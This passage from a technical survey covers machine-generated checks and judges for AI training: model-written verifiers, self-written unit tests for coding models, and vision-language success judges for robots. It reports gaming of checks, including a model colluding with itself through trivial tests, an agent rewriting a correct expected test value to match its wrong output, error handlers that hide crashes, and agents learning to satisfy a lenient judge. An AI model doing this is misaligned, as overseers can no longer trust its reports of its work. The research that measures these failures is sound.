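Another experiment compares the two sets of tasks without a judge. Llama-3.1-70B attempted both sets, and the 8B model learned from all of the larger model's attempts, successful or not. The 8B model averaged 32.2% with the Self-Challenging tasks and 30.1% with PAE's, so better tasks alone raised the average by about 2 points.

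The remaining 8 or so points should not be credited to the checks. A weak model may only flounder on a vague task, even if a stronger model can do something instructive with it. The developers report no run that used the prompted judge on the Self-Challenging tasks, which would have been needed to separate the effect of the checks from that of the tasks.

The checks still worked under stronger training. On the calculation tasks, reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 43.2%, compared with 31.8% from imitation alone. Both rates come from the benchmark's own tests, not the training checks. Training on tasks that people had helped design and inspect still led to better results than training on the generated ones.

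The filters add a lot of computation. Only 5.2% of proposals survive them, so a set of 800 retail tasks requires about 15,000 proposals. Generating the retail tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, while the attempts took 24 hours. The developers couldn't avoid much of this computation by using fewer tasks and more attempts at each. On the calculation tests, extra attempts slightly lowered the score when the agent trained on 200 tasks, and gave steady gains only with 800.

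### VerifierBench: how well current models write checks

Llama-3.1-8B was a small model even in 2025. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models on writing checks for fixed tasks, which separates this skill from inventing tasks. Each model received the instruction and environment that an agent would get, and had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects the rest.

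The benchmark has 222 tasks. A check should accept 1,566 of the hidden cases, including alternative solutions and harmless format changes, and reject the other 3,427, including unfinished work, near misses and deliberate attacks such as faked signs of success.

The researchers also excluded 45 of the 267 original tasks because of faults in the benchmarks they came from. In 35 cases, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. On a few software tasks, an empty test report earned full credit, so a submission that changed nothing could pass.

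When all the models used the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra's checks were the most accurate. They accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, a balanced accuracy of 81%. The weakest model had a balanced accuracy of 55%, slightly above chance. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.

Accepting valid solutions was the main difficulty, especially when the check had to examine more than a list of tool calls:

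| Kind of task | What the check examines | Valid solutions accepted, average of 19 models | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The functions called and their arguments | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State | The agent's actions and their effect on the environment | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code | A proposed change to a program | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The state tasks include an updated version of Tau-Bench, so their checks are the kind that the Self-Challenging proposer had to write for its retail tasks. No model accepted even half of the valid solutions on the state tasks.

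Most of these errors came from checks that rejected every case they received. Across nine models whose results Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, such checks produced 88% to 96% of wrong rejections. Testing each check on one correct solution would have caught all of these checks.

The published figures allow an estimate of that test's effect. In a separate set of 222 checks by GPT-6 Astra, 75 rejected every solution. The full set accepted 64% of valid solutions and 5% of invalid ones. Without those 75 checks, the figures would be about 97% and 8%. Requiring each check to accept at least one solution would therefore fix most of the wrong rejections. Lenient checks would then be the larger problem, which failure cases help address.

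But the test requires a correct solution, and even strong models can fail to produce one or run it. Eight of the faulty checks that the researchers examined had never accepted a complete solution when GPT-6 Astra submitted them. A higher reasoning setting changed the model's balanced accuracy by less than a point, while the number of state and code tasks on which it ran out of permitted test runs rose from 4 to 77 out of 127.

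The researchers also read selected checks to find out why they rejected valid solutions. The usual fault was a requirement that the task didn't contain:

- For a banking task, the check had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup. It rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup.
- In a retail task, the customer had ordered three office items. The check identified them by keyword, and its list of keywords didn't include headphones, so it counted only two and rejected every valid solution.
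- For a repair to Django, a web framework, the check rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. The task allowed such changes, and all four valid solutions made one.

These examples explain how the errors arise, but the researchers chose them from known failures, so they don't show how common each type is.

The Django check had passed the same sort of filter that the Self-Challenging method uses, so the method could let similar bad checks through. GPT-6 Astra had tested the check on a correct repair, an incorrect repair and an empty one, and got the right verdict each time. Its correct repair happened to change a different file. A proposer's example solution is likely to satisfy any unnecessary requirement in its own check, and failure cases can't expose the requirement because the check is supposed to reject them. An agent trained on such a task would be penalized for valid solutions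 that don't meet the requirement.

Other checks were too lenient. For a task that involved changing a user's location, Claude Opus 4.8's check tested the new location but did not properly test whether the user's name and email had stayed the same. It accepted 12 of 18 invalid solutions. The skateboard check has a similar gap.

Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition in a check back to the task's requirements, then testing the check on altered solutions. It should pass a solution that changes only something the task leaves open, such as which file a repair edits, and fail one that breaks a single requirement. They haven't yet measured how much this improves the checks.

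## Coding models that write their own unit tests

The Self-Challenging proposer's checks have to examine a shop's database or a website. Programming tasks allow a simpler generated check, the unit test, which consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return. A program passes the test if it returns that output when run on the input, and the share of tests it passes can serve as its reward.

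A unit test written by a model can be flawed in two ways. Its expected output may be wrong, because the model had to work out the answer without a correct program to run. Such a test rejects correct programs and accepts any program that produces the same wrong output. Or the expected output may be right, but the input doesn't trigger the bug, so a faulty program passes.

### A bug that a sensible test misses

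Suppose the task is to list every distinct pair of numbers that adds up to a target:

```python
def pairs(nums, target):
    nums.sort()
    found = []
    left, right = 0, len(nums) - 1
    while left < right:
        total = nums[left] + nums[right]
        if total == target:
            found.append([nums[left], nums[right]])
            left += 1
            right -= 1
        elif total < target:
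            left += 1
        else:
            right -= 1
    return found
```

The function sorts the list and works inward from both ends. After finding a pair, it should skip repeats of the same numbers, but it doesn't. A tester who thought of repeats might try `[1, 1, 1]` with a target of 2. The function correctly returns the pair once because the two positions meet in the middle after the first match. It returns the pair twice only if the list has a fourth 1.

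*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case about triples of numbers, which this example simplifies. The faulty program in the paper passed all eight of the dataset's own tests and all eight that a model wrote before training. After training, the model wrote the input `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`, which exposes the bug.

### CURE: learning from which programs pass which tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one language model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on trusted tests that come with the problem.

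Only the trusted tests determine a program's reward. They also sort the programs into correct ones, which pass all the trusted tests, and incorrect ones. Each generated test then earns a reward as follows:

- If it accepts every correct program, it gains a point for each incorrect program it rejects.
- If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for each incorrect program it accepts.

For example, if 6 of the 16 programs are correct:

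| Generated test | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output, revealing input | 6 of 6 | 3 of 10 | +7 |
| True output, easy input | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| False output that no program returns | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| False output that matches a common bug | 0 of 6 | 4 of 10 | −4 |

The incorrect programs serve the same purpose as the failure cases in Self-Challenging Agents, and their mistakes are ones the model really makes. But if none of the 16 programs is correct, the results can't be used to check whether an expected output is correct.

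#### When the tests pick the right program

After training, the model can use its tests to choose among its own programs by picking the one that passes the most. CURE's developers proved that, with enough independent tests, a correct program will almost certainly outscore an incorrect one if μ is positive, where

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)f

Here p is the share of tests with a true expected output, a is the chance that an incorrect program passes a true test, and f is the chance that it passes a false one. The first term is how often a test favors the correct program, and the second is how often it favors the incorrect one. The reward for a test is an estimate of μ.

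The method therefore assumes that false tests seldom favor incorrect programs. In one experiment, training brought a to 36.5% and f to 9.1%. At those rates, μ is positive if more than about 12.5% of the tests are true, so even a set of mostly false tests can be enough to pick the right program. If f were 60% because the programs and tests shared a mistake, about 49% of the tests would have to be true for μ to be positive.

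Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail on ambiguous problems and on problems with only two possible answers. If the answer must be yes or no, every program that gets an input wrong will pass a false test on that input.

#### Results

CURE trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 programming-contest problems. Across five benchmarks, the share of tests with correct expected outputs rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points, while the share of programs that were correct on the first attempt rose by 5.3 points. Writing a correct test is often easier than solving the problem because the model can choose, and is instructed to choose, an input whose output it can work out by hand. Tests with easy inputs may miss bugs, and this measure of accuracy doesn't account for that.

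In another experiment, a trained 4B model wrote the tests that supplied the rewards for training a 14B model. The gains were similar to those from trusted tests. Generated tests can therefore replace trusted ones in a later round of training, at least over the 150 steps of this experiment, but the 4B model had first learned from trusted tests.

### Code-A1: should the tester see the program?

CURE's tester reads the problem but not the programs. Code-A1 argues that such a tester writes generic tests, which miss bugs specific to one program. A tester that can read the program can target its weak points. But if one model writes both the programs and the tests, it can collude with itself by writing trivial tests that its own programs pass.

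Code-A1's reward weights show how a single model that writes both programs and tests could gain by colluding with itself. Let r be the share of tests that a program passes. The coder's reward is r, and in the simplest case a tester whose tests are all valid receives 0.5 + 0.5(1 − r). A single model trained on the sum would receive 1 + 0.5r, so it would maximize its reward by making the tests as easy as possible. The incentive is weaker if training credits each job only with its own reward. The experiments don't measure how often collusion would occur, because the single-model comparison system never shows its tester the program.

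Code-A1 instead trains two models, a coder that is rewarded more when its programs pass tests and a tester that is rewarded more when they fail. The tester reads each program and writes tests for it. The system then runs every test on a reference solution supplied with the problem. It discards invalid and repeated tests, and replaces any wrong expected output with the reference solution's output.

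Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests are valid as written. When the developers removed this half, training became unstable and the tester found hard inputs mostly by chance. When they rewarded validity alone, the tester wrote trivial tests. The system also stores tests that earlier programs failed and runs new programs on them, so that old bugs don't return.

The developers compared the resulting coders on three benchmarks:

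| Size of coder | Before training | Trained on the dataset's tests | One model, tester can't see the program | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 did best at every model size, but it beat the dataset's fixed tests by about a point or less. The more useful result is that generated tests matched the fixed ones.

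Letting the tester read the program seems to matter more than having two models. When the developers hid the program from the 1.5B tester, the coder's score fell from 57.0% to 55.0%, slightly below the single-model system's 55.9%. Separate models help mainly by making it safer to show the tester the program.

The method also relies heavily on the reference solution to correct the tester's expected outputs. On a separate benchmark, only about 37% of the trained 7B tester's tests were correct. If its accuracy was similar on the training problems, most of its expected outputs would have been wrong without the corrections.

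### ACE: inputs without expected outputs

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids false expected outputs by using tests that have none. One model writes both the programs and the test inputs, and a program fails an input only if it crashes or doesn't finish in time. The model learns to favor inputs that make some but not all of the 16 programs fail. If all of them fail, the system discards the input because it may break the problem's rules. This can also discard a valid input that exposes a bug common to every program.

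A tester that checks only for crashes can use inputs whose correct answers it can't work out. But it will miss wrong answers that don't cause a crash. The `pairs` function above returns duplicates without crashing, so it would pass on every valid input of reasonable size.

ACE therefore still needs trusted tests. A program can enter the training data only if it passes at least 80% of them and survives at least 30% of the generated inputs. Huang and colleagues warn that a model could learn to wrap its programs in error handlers that hide crashes.

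ACE raised a 4B model's success on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, from 41.7% to 46.7%. In a separate comparison, replacing the trained tester with a random one lowered the score by about 4 points, which suggests the choice of inputs mattered. Comparisons with CURE are less reliable. Huang and colleagues measured CURE's 4B model at 24.0% on CodeContests, while CURE's developers reported 54.6%, so the two teams must have tested it under very different conditions.

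None of these three systems invents its own problems, and each relies on an outside source of correct answers:

| System | Training problems | Source of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 4,500 from CodeContests | Trusted tests |
| Code-A1 | 9,688 from KodCode | A reference solution for each problem |
| ACE | About 4,500 from CodeContests | Trusted tests, with a pass mark of 80% |

Code-A1's developers describe KodCode's tests as human-annotated, although the dataset is labeled synthetic in its title. The comparison with those tests may therefore be weak evidence about handwritten tests.

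### When the solution and the tests share an error

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves a model's code without trusted answers or further training. For each new problem, the model writes a set of programs and a set of tests, then improves both by looking for agreement between them. The method rates programs by how many tests they pass, and tests by how many programs pass them. If only a few programs pass a test, the model rewrites it, because those programs and the test may share the same faulty logic.

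With a 7B model, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, and the share of problems solved rose from 22.1% to 33.2%. Agreement between programs is therefore often a good guide to correctness. But the method relies on correct programs agreeing while wrong ones differ. If most of the programs misread the problem in the same way, agreement favors the wrong answer.

#### A false statement in the problem

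*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created such misreadings by adding a false statement to programming problems, such as that the input list is already sorted. The hidden tests used for grading stayed the same. For each problem, a model wrote 64 programs and its own tests, and the system chose the program that passed the most of these tests.

The false statement affected the tests as well as the programs. In tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, it reduced the share of list inputs that were unsorted from 40.6% to 21.8%, so fewer tests could catch a program that worked only on sorted lists. Adding a true but irrelevant statement had almost no effect.

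The chosen program was correct on 85.8% of problems without the false statement and 72.0% with it. On 4.7% of problems without the false statement and 12.0% with it, the model had written a correct program, but the tests led the system to choose a wrong one.

To isolate the role of the tests, He and colleagues kept the same programs and removed the false statement only from the tester's prompt. The rate of these mistaken choices fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on the tester. Keeping the false statement and increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 helped less, making no difference on one benchmark and lowering the rate by 2.6 points on another. CURE's proof that more tests lead to better choices applies only when the tests are independent, and these tests were all based on the same false statement.

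The experiment used these tests to choose a program, not to train a model. But a training system that used them as rewards would reinforce the same wrong programs.

#### Shared errors that nobody planted

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found shared errors in ordinary work. They gave agents 17 tasks in finite-element analysis, which calculates how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could write and run their own tests before submitting a program. The researchers examined all 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation.

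In 71 of these cases (28.5%), the program and its tests shared an unvalidated assumption or error. For example, Kimi K3, an open language model, misinterpreted a material property and used that misinterpretation in both the program and the tests' expected results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

In another 12.0% of cases, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program. In one, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output. The most common problem, found in 73.1% of the failures, was that the tests covered too few situations. A case could belong to several categories.

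The 28.5% figure applies only to failed submissions. The agents submitted 926 programs, so the 71 cases are about 8% of the total. Three language models categorized the 249 failed submissions and agreed completely on only 104. A fourth model decided the rest, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The researchers then had a separate agent do the testing. It could run the program but not read its source code. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8% when GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them. When each model wrote programs alone, without running them, the figures were 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Some of the improvement may come from running and revising the program rather than from using a separate tester. The researchers didn't test either model as a single agent that could do both.

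Hamdi and colleagues also found that, working without feedback, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tests. A model's success rate at coding is therefore a poor guide to how far its tests can be trusted.

### Absolute Zero: letting the program define the answer

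*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of task, for which no one has to guess the expected output. A language model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or infer the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

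When the model predicts an output, it earns 1 if its answer matches Python's and 0 otherwise. The `pairs` function would work as a task of this kind. For the list `[1, 1, 1, 1]` and a target of 2, the correct answer is the same pair twice, because that is what the function returns. The repeated pair isn't a bug here because the task doesn't require distinct pairs.

Running a program once shows whether it returned a value, crashed, or ran out of time on a given input, but not what it would do with other inputs or whether it does what somebody wanted. In CURE, Python can confirm that a program returned 6, but the claim that 6 is correct has to come from elsewhere. If that claim is a model's guess, running the program doesn't make the guess more reliable.

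Zhao and colleagues chose to check predictions by running the code in Python, partly because models can learn to exploit a learned judge. This check gives no reward for a wrong prediction, however persuasive, but it can still reward a lucky guess, for instance when a program returns only true or false.

Absolute Zero trains a model without outside problems or answers, but only on questions about what programs do. Results on outside benchmarks suggest that this training also improves other skills. A 7B coding model gained an average of 15.2 points on mathematics benchmarks after training only on code tasks that it had set itself.

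Execution also can't show whether a task is worth practicing, so the system estimates this from the task's difficulty. The reward for proposing a task is zero if the model always or never solves it, and 1 minus the success rate otherwise. A task that the model solves one time in eight therefore gets a reward of 0.875, whether it teaches a useful skill or just involves a long, pointless calculation.

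## Robot manipulation: how often vision-language judges are wrong

People chose the tasks in the main tests of vision-language judges for robots, but the results matter for self-proposed tasks because robots that choose what to practice use the same kind of judge. OMNI-EPIC rejected such judges as too inaccurate and used generated code to check the simulator's state instead, but that isn't possible on a physical robot, which has no simulator state to check.

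*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes SOAR, a system that ran five robot arms for several weeks. An open VLM, CogVLM, picked each task from a list. People wrote the list because CogVLM couldn't reliably identify which tasks the robot could physically do. After each attempt, CogVLM judged success by answering a question about the last image, such as whether the green block was in the bowl. On 546 attempts that the researchers labeled by hand, it accepted every real success, but only 63% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. These results and its 79% accuracy imply that it accepted about a third of all failures.

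The robots' success rate still doubled, partly because of how SOAR learns. One model turns the instruction into an image of the goal, and another learns to reach goal images. In training, the goal is often an image of a state the robot reached later in the same attempt. A failed attempt that CogVLM marked as a success therefore still teaches the robot how to reach the state it ended up in. An agent that learns directly from the instruction and the judge's verdict doesn't have this protection.

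More recent robots choose their tasks more freely. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that invents its own tasks in simulation and saves the code that worked. It reads success from the simulator where it can, and otherwise uses a custom check or a visual judgment. The developers list its heavy reliance on verification by vision-language models as a limitation.

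### Success as a visual question

Du and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. People watched recordings and marked when the task succeeded. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of eight frames and paired each clip with a question, such as whether the robot had inserted the medium gear. The right answer was yes if the clip ended with the task completed. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM, on these questions and compared it with detectors that other teams had built for each setting.

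They tested the detectors in a simulated playroom and on a real robot arm that put gears on pegs:

| Test | Detector built for the setting | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Playroom: new recordings of known tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Playroom: new agents doing known tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Playroom: new agents doing new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Medium gear: usual camera | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Medium gear: different camera | 53.1% | 89.8% |
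| Medium gear: extra objects in view | 85.0% | 95.6% |

All the figures are balanced accuracy. People scored about 88% in the playroom because they sometimes disagreed with one another. Both detectors' results with the usual camera may be too high, since that test set included the recordings they had trained on.

Flamingo handled new behavior and new scenes well. When the camera changed, its score fell by less than 10 points across all six gear tasks, while the scores of detectors built for those tasks fell by 11 to 48 points. It did much worse on new tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training data had included arcs and triangles. Its score of 59.3% on new tasks is better than chance, but it would be a poor basis for training a robot on tasks that nobody had labeled. On videos of people doing everyday chores, Flamingo scored 99% on its training data and 62% on new videos.

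### FailBench: 13 detectors on 14 sources

Most later detectors were also tested on data from the project that produced them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on recordings from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 simulated. The recordings covered 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 failed. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or created by altering the data.

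The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors raised the score by only about 2 points and cost three times as much.

The averages hide large differences between sources:

| Source | Kind of task | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Six tasks with staged failures | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
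| PhAIL | Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| ArmnetBench | Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| RH20T | Many skills, with a person controlling the robot | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembling and removing small parts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the evidence a judge needs. Moving an apple into a bowl changes a large part of the image, and a judge only has to recognize the objects and where they are. When a robot pushes a connector into a socket, the judge has to tell whether two parts are touching in the right way. That may affect only a few dozen pixels, so success and failure can look almost the same.

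The researchers measured the low scores on assembly, but they based the explanation on an informal reading of some of the errors and didn't sort every failure by the evidence it required. They also suggest that judges may do badly on REASSEMBLE because its particular board is unfamiliar to them. I think the first explanation is probably right, since it also fits the kinds of mistakes they found, but the benchmark doesn't separate the two causes.

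### Do judges lean toward success?

When the evidence was unclear, the judges often defaulted to reporting success. Navasardyan and colleagues found this mainly by reading the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B wrote before its answers. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma's reasoning still described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma counted that attempt as a success too. It also counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and given it half a turn.

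More reasoning is unlikely to fix this. Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464.

These examples don't show how common the bias is, and the benchmark's figures suggest that it varies by model. One of the 13 detectors, RoboFAC-7B, answers "failure" to almost everything, so its errors are nearly all the real successes in the benchmark. The more errors another detector shares with it, the more real successes that detector must have rejected. Gemini shares few errors with RoboFAC-7B, and Gemma shares many. Combined with their balanced accuracy, the published overlaps give the rough estimates in the first two rows below:

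| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision if 10% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 84% | about 36% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-31B | about 67% | about 15% | 33% |
| SOAR's CogVLM | 100% | about 33% | 25% |
| *OSCAR*'s judge | 66% | 10% | 42% |

By this estimate, Gemini leans toward judging attempts successful, but Gemma rejects real successes more often than it accepts failures. Gemma's reasoning on the apple and the grapes is therefore not representative of its errors overall. The last row comes from *OSCAR* (2026), which describes a model that generates robot videos. *OSCAR* tested its VLM judge on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successful. The judge seldom accepted a failure but rejected a third of the successes.

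The judges assessed different attempts, so the table doesn't rank them. It does show that designers need to measure whether a robot judge is lenient before correcting for leniency. It also shows that Gemini's higher score on FailBench doesn't make it the better choice for training on hard new tasks, where Gemma's precision would probably be higher.

### Why detectors built for the job did worse

Five of the detectors in FailBench had been fine-tuned specifically to recognize robot failures. All five scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. They also scored below the models from which their developers had made them, although for two of the five the difference was negligible:

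| Fine-tuned detector | Its score | Score of its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Some of the original results had looked much better because of how the developers measured them. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. RoboFAC-7B misclassified 28 of the 30 successful attempts as failures on FailBench's sample from the same source, in which half the attempts were successful.

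Guardian, by contrast, did learn something useful. It easily beat its starting model on two sets of failures from its own developers' project, but did worse on the other sources.

A detector with a low average score can still be useful on suitable tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that RoboReward-8B supplied the rewards for training a real robot arm in two settings it had not seen before. Its rewards worked much better than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, and closed much of the gap to rewards from a person. Both tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer, involve movement that a camera can easily see.

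### Cropping the image

Navasardyan and colleagues also tried cropping the images the judge sees. Gemini used four frames and the instruction to draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. It then judged the recording again with the images from fixed cameras cropped to that rectangle. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

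The largest gain, almost 11 points, came on a simulated source with wide views and small objects. On two other sources, the score fell by 4 points or more. Assembly improved only from 0.567 to 0.591.

Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. In a test with Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked nearly as well as cropping, while enlarging the cropped image removed most of the benefit. Neither change adds detail that the original image lacked.

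Adding text can make judges less accurate. Zhao and Yang (2026) found in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* that claims of progress in a log can lead a judge to contradict what the images show.

### RoboJev: 95% on one robot, 78% elsewhere

A month after FailBench, a new detector, RoboJev-27B, did much better on a single type of robot. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, built it by fine-tuning a 27B VLM on 52,598 recorded attempts. It takes ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras, and outputs a probability of success.

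Chen tested RoboJev on 268 new attempts by SO-101 arms, an inexpensive type of robot that also appeared in the training data. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for the model it started from. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups that were not in the robot training data, RoboJev scored 78.2% and its starting model 79.4%, so the training brought no clear benefit there.

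Guardian shows the same pattern more strongly:

| Detector | Test data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | Its own type of robot | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| RoboJev | Unfamiliar setups | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Guardian | Two sources from its own project | 56.9% | 79.6% |
| Guardian | The other 11 sources | 63.9% | 59.6% |

RoboJev's 95.2% and FailBench's 0.77 can both be right because the test conditions differed. RoboJev had learned from recordings with the same kind of arm, cameras and workspace as in its test, while FailBench deliberately mixed many kinds of each. On unfamiliar setups, RoboJev's score was close to the best score on FailBench.

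But familiarity explains only part of the difference. The SO-101 recordings must also have been easier to judge, because RoboJev's starting model did almost 9 points better on them than on the unfamiliar attempts before any training on robot data. GPT-6 Astra, which received only four images from the main camera, scored 93.3% on the SO-101 attempts and 77.8% on the unfamiliar ones.

The choice of recordings matters even within a single source. Both studies used ArmnetBench, where Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.71 in FailBench. Chen's sample came from seven robot policies, whereas FailBench took attempts only from the most successful one. A better policy probably fails in less obvious ways, such as placing a part slightly off target. Newer models may also account for some of the improvement, but on another source that both studies used, the newer GPT and Claude models scored between 73.9% and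 79.1% on Chen's clips, while Gemini scored 0.83 on FailBench's.

For robots that invent their own tasks, it matters whether the task or the setup is unfamiliar to the judge. Chen left two tasks, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg, out of the robot training data. RoboJev still scored 92.5% on them, though its starting model got only one fewer of the 80 attempts right. New tasks on a familiar setup therefore seem much less of a problem than they were for Flamingo in 2023, although two tasks are a small sample. This could help a robot that practices in one place, because its designers could label some attempts there and measure the judge's errors before relying on it.

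They would need to do that again after moving the robot. RoboJev's probabilities were reliable on the SO-101 attempts but often too low on the unfamiliar setups, so a pass mark chosen on the SO-101 attempts would reject too many successes on those setups. Chen also examined the test sets while developing the detector, so even the results on unfamiliar setups may be slightly optimistic.

### What a camera misses when a robot inserts a peg

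Some recordings don't show enough for anyone to judge the outcome. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot owners had shared online, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. RoboJev's accuracy of 93.3% was measured only on the other 135.

Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a tight hole and stops 3 millimeters short. If the image is 640 pixels wide and shows a meter of table, the error is about two pixels high. The gripper may also hide the hole until the robot lets go. Images of the peg reaching the right place and the arm pushing down suggest success, but they don't show whether the peg went in.

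Different failures call for different evidence:

| What went wrong | What the main camera shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The peg is resting on the rim | A peg standing over the hole | A close view from the side |
| The peg is jammed partway in | A peg in the hole | A side view, or the force on the robot's wrist |
| The gripper closed beside the peg | The gripper and peg overlapping | A second camera, or the width of the gripper's opening |
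| The peg is in the wrong hole | The mistake itself | No other sensor needed |

Robot engineers have long divided the work between sensors in this way. According to *Compare Contact Model-based Control and Contact Model-free Learning* (2019), a survey of methods for inserting pegs, cameras suit loose fits and weak contact forces, while systems for tight fits have used force sensors. *Autonomous Industrial Assembly using Force, Torque, and RGB-D sensing* (2020) gives the example of a robot tilting a bearing into a hole. In successful insertions, the twisting force on the wrist rose until the bearing cleared the edge of the hole, whereas it kept rising if the bearing never went in.

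Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but none of the detectors received them, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much those recordings would help a judge on assembly.

Force readings also need interpreting. The normal pattern depends on the peg, the hole and the speed of the arm. An engineer can work it out for one fixed task, but a robot that keeps inventing tasks would need a model to decide each time which readings count as success. The model's criteria would be a generated check, with the same risk of testing for the wrong thing. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, found a similar trade-off across about 150 methods of checking robots' work. The easier a verdict was to get, the less information it gave about whether the robot had done the task.

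## How training teaches an agent to satisfy the judge

SOAR's robots improved even though their judge accepted about a third of all failures. ZeroGUI's agent also improved, although almost four in ten of its rewarded attempts were probably failures. But training on a faulty judge's verdicts can make an agent better at satisfying the judge and worse at the task. The outcome depends largely on whether the judge accepts some kinds of failure much more often than others.

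### Why a faulty judge can still help

Let b again be the agent's true success rate, and T and F the shares of successes and failures that the judge accepts. If every accepted attempt earns 1 and every other attempt earns 0, the average reward is

bT + (1 − b)F = F + b(T − F)

If T is greater than F and neither changes, the agent can raise its average reward only by succeeding more often. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, increasing the true success rate from 10% to 50% raises the average reward from 0.18 to 0.50.

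The judge doesn't need high precision to raise the agent's true success rate. Here T/F is 9, meaning the judge is nine times as likely to accept a success as a failure, so each round of perfectly imitating the accepted attempts would multiply the agent's ratio of successes to failures by 9. An agent that starts with 1% true success would reach 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three.

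In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled training that compares several attempts at the same task. In their model, the agent learns the task if T is greater than F and unlearns it if T is less than F, while the size of the difference mostly affects the speed. They tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs and adding random errors to the verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when T was above F and fell when it was below.

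The argument assumes that the judge is equally likely to pass any failure. Real judges make more systematic mistakes, such as counting an object as placed when the robot has only picked it up.

### One failure that always passes

Suppose an agent's attempts fall into three groups:

- 20% are real successes, and the judge accepts 70% of them.
- 1% show a faulty behavior that the judge always accepts, such as ending with a particular claim of success.
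- 79% are other failures, and the judge accepts 5% of them.

Overall, this judge accepts only about 6% of failures, so T is far above F.

Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the agent's behaviors have changed, multiplied by a number called beta. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a standard solution:

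new probability ∝ old probability × exp(acceptance rate / beta)

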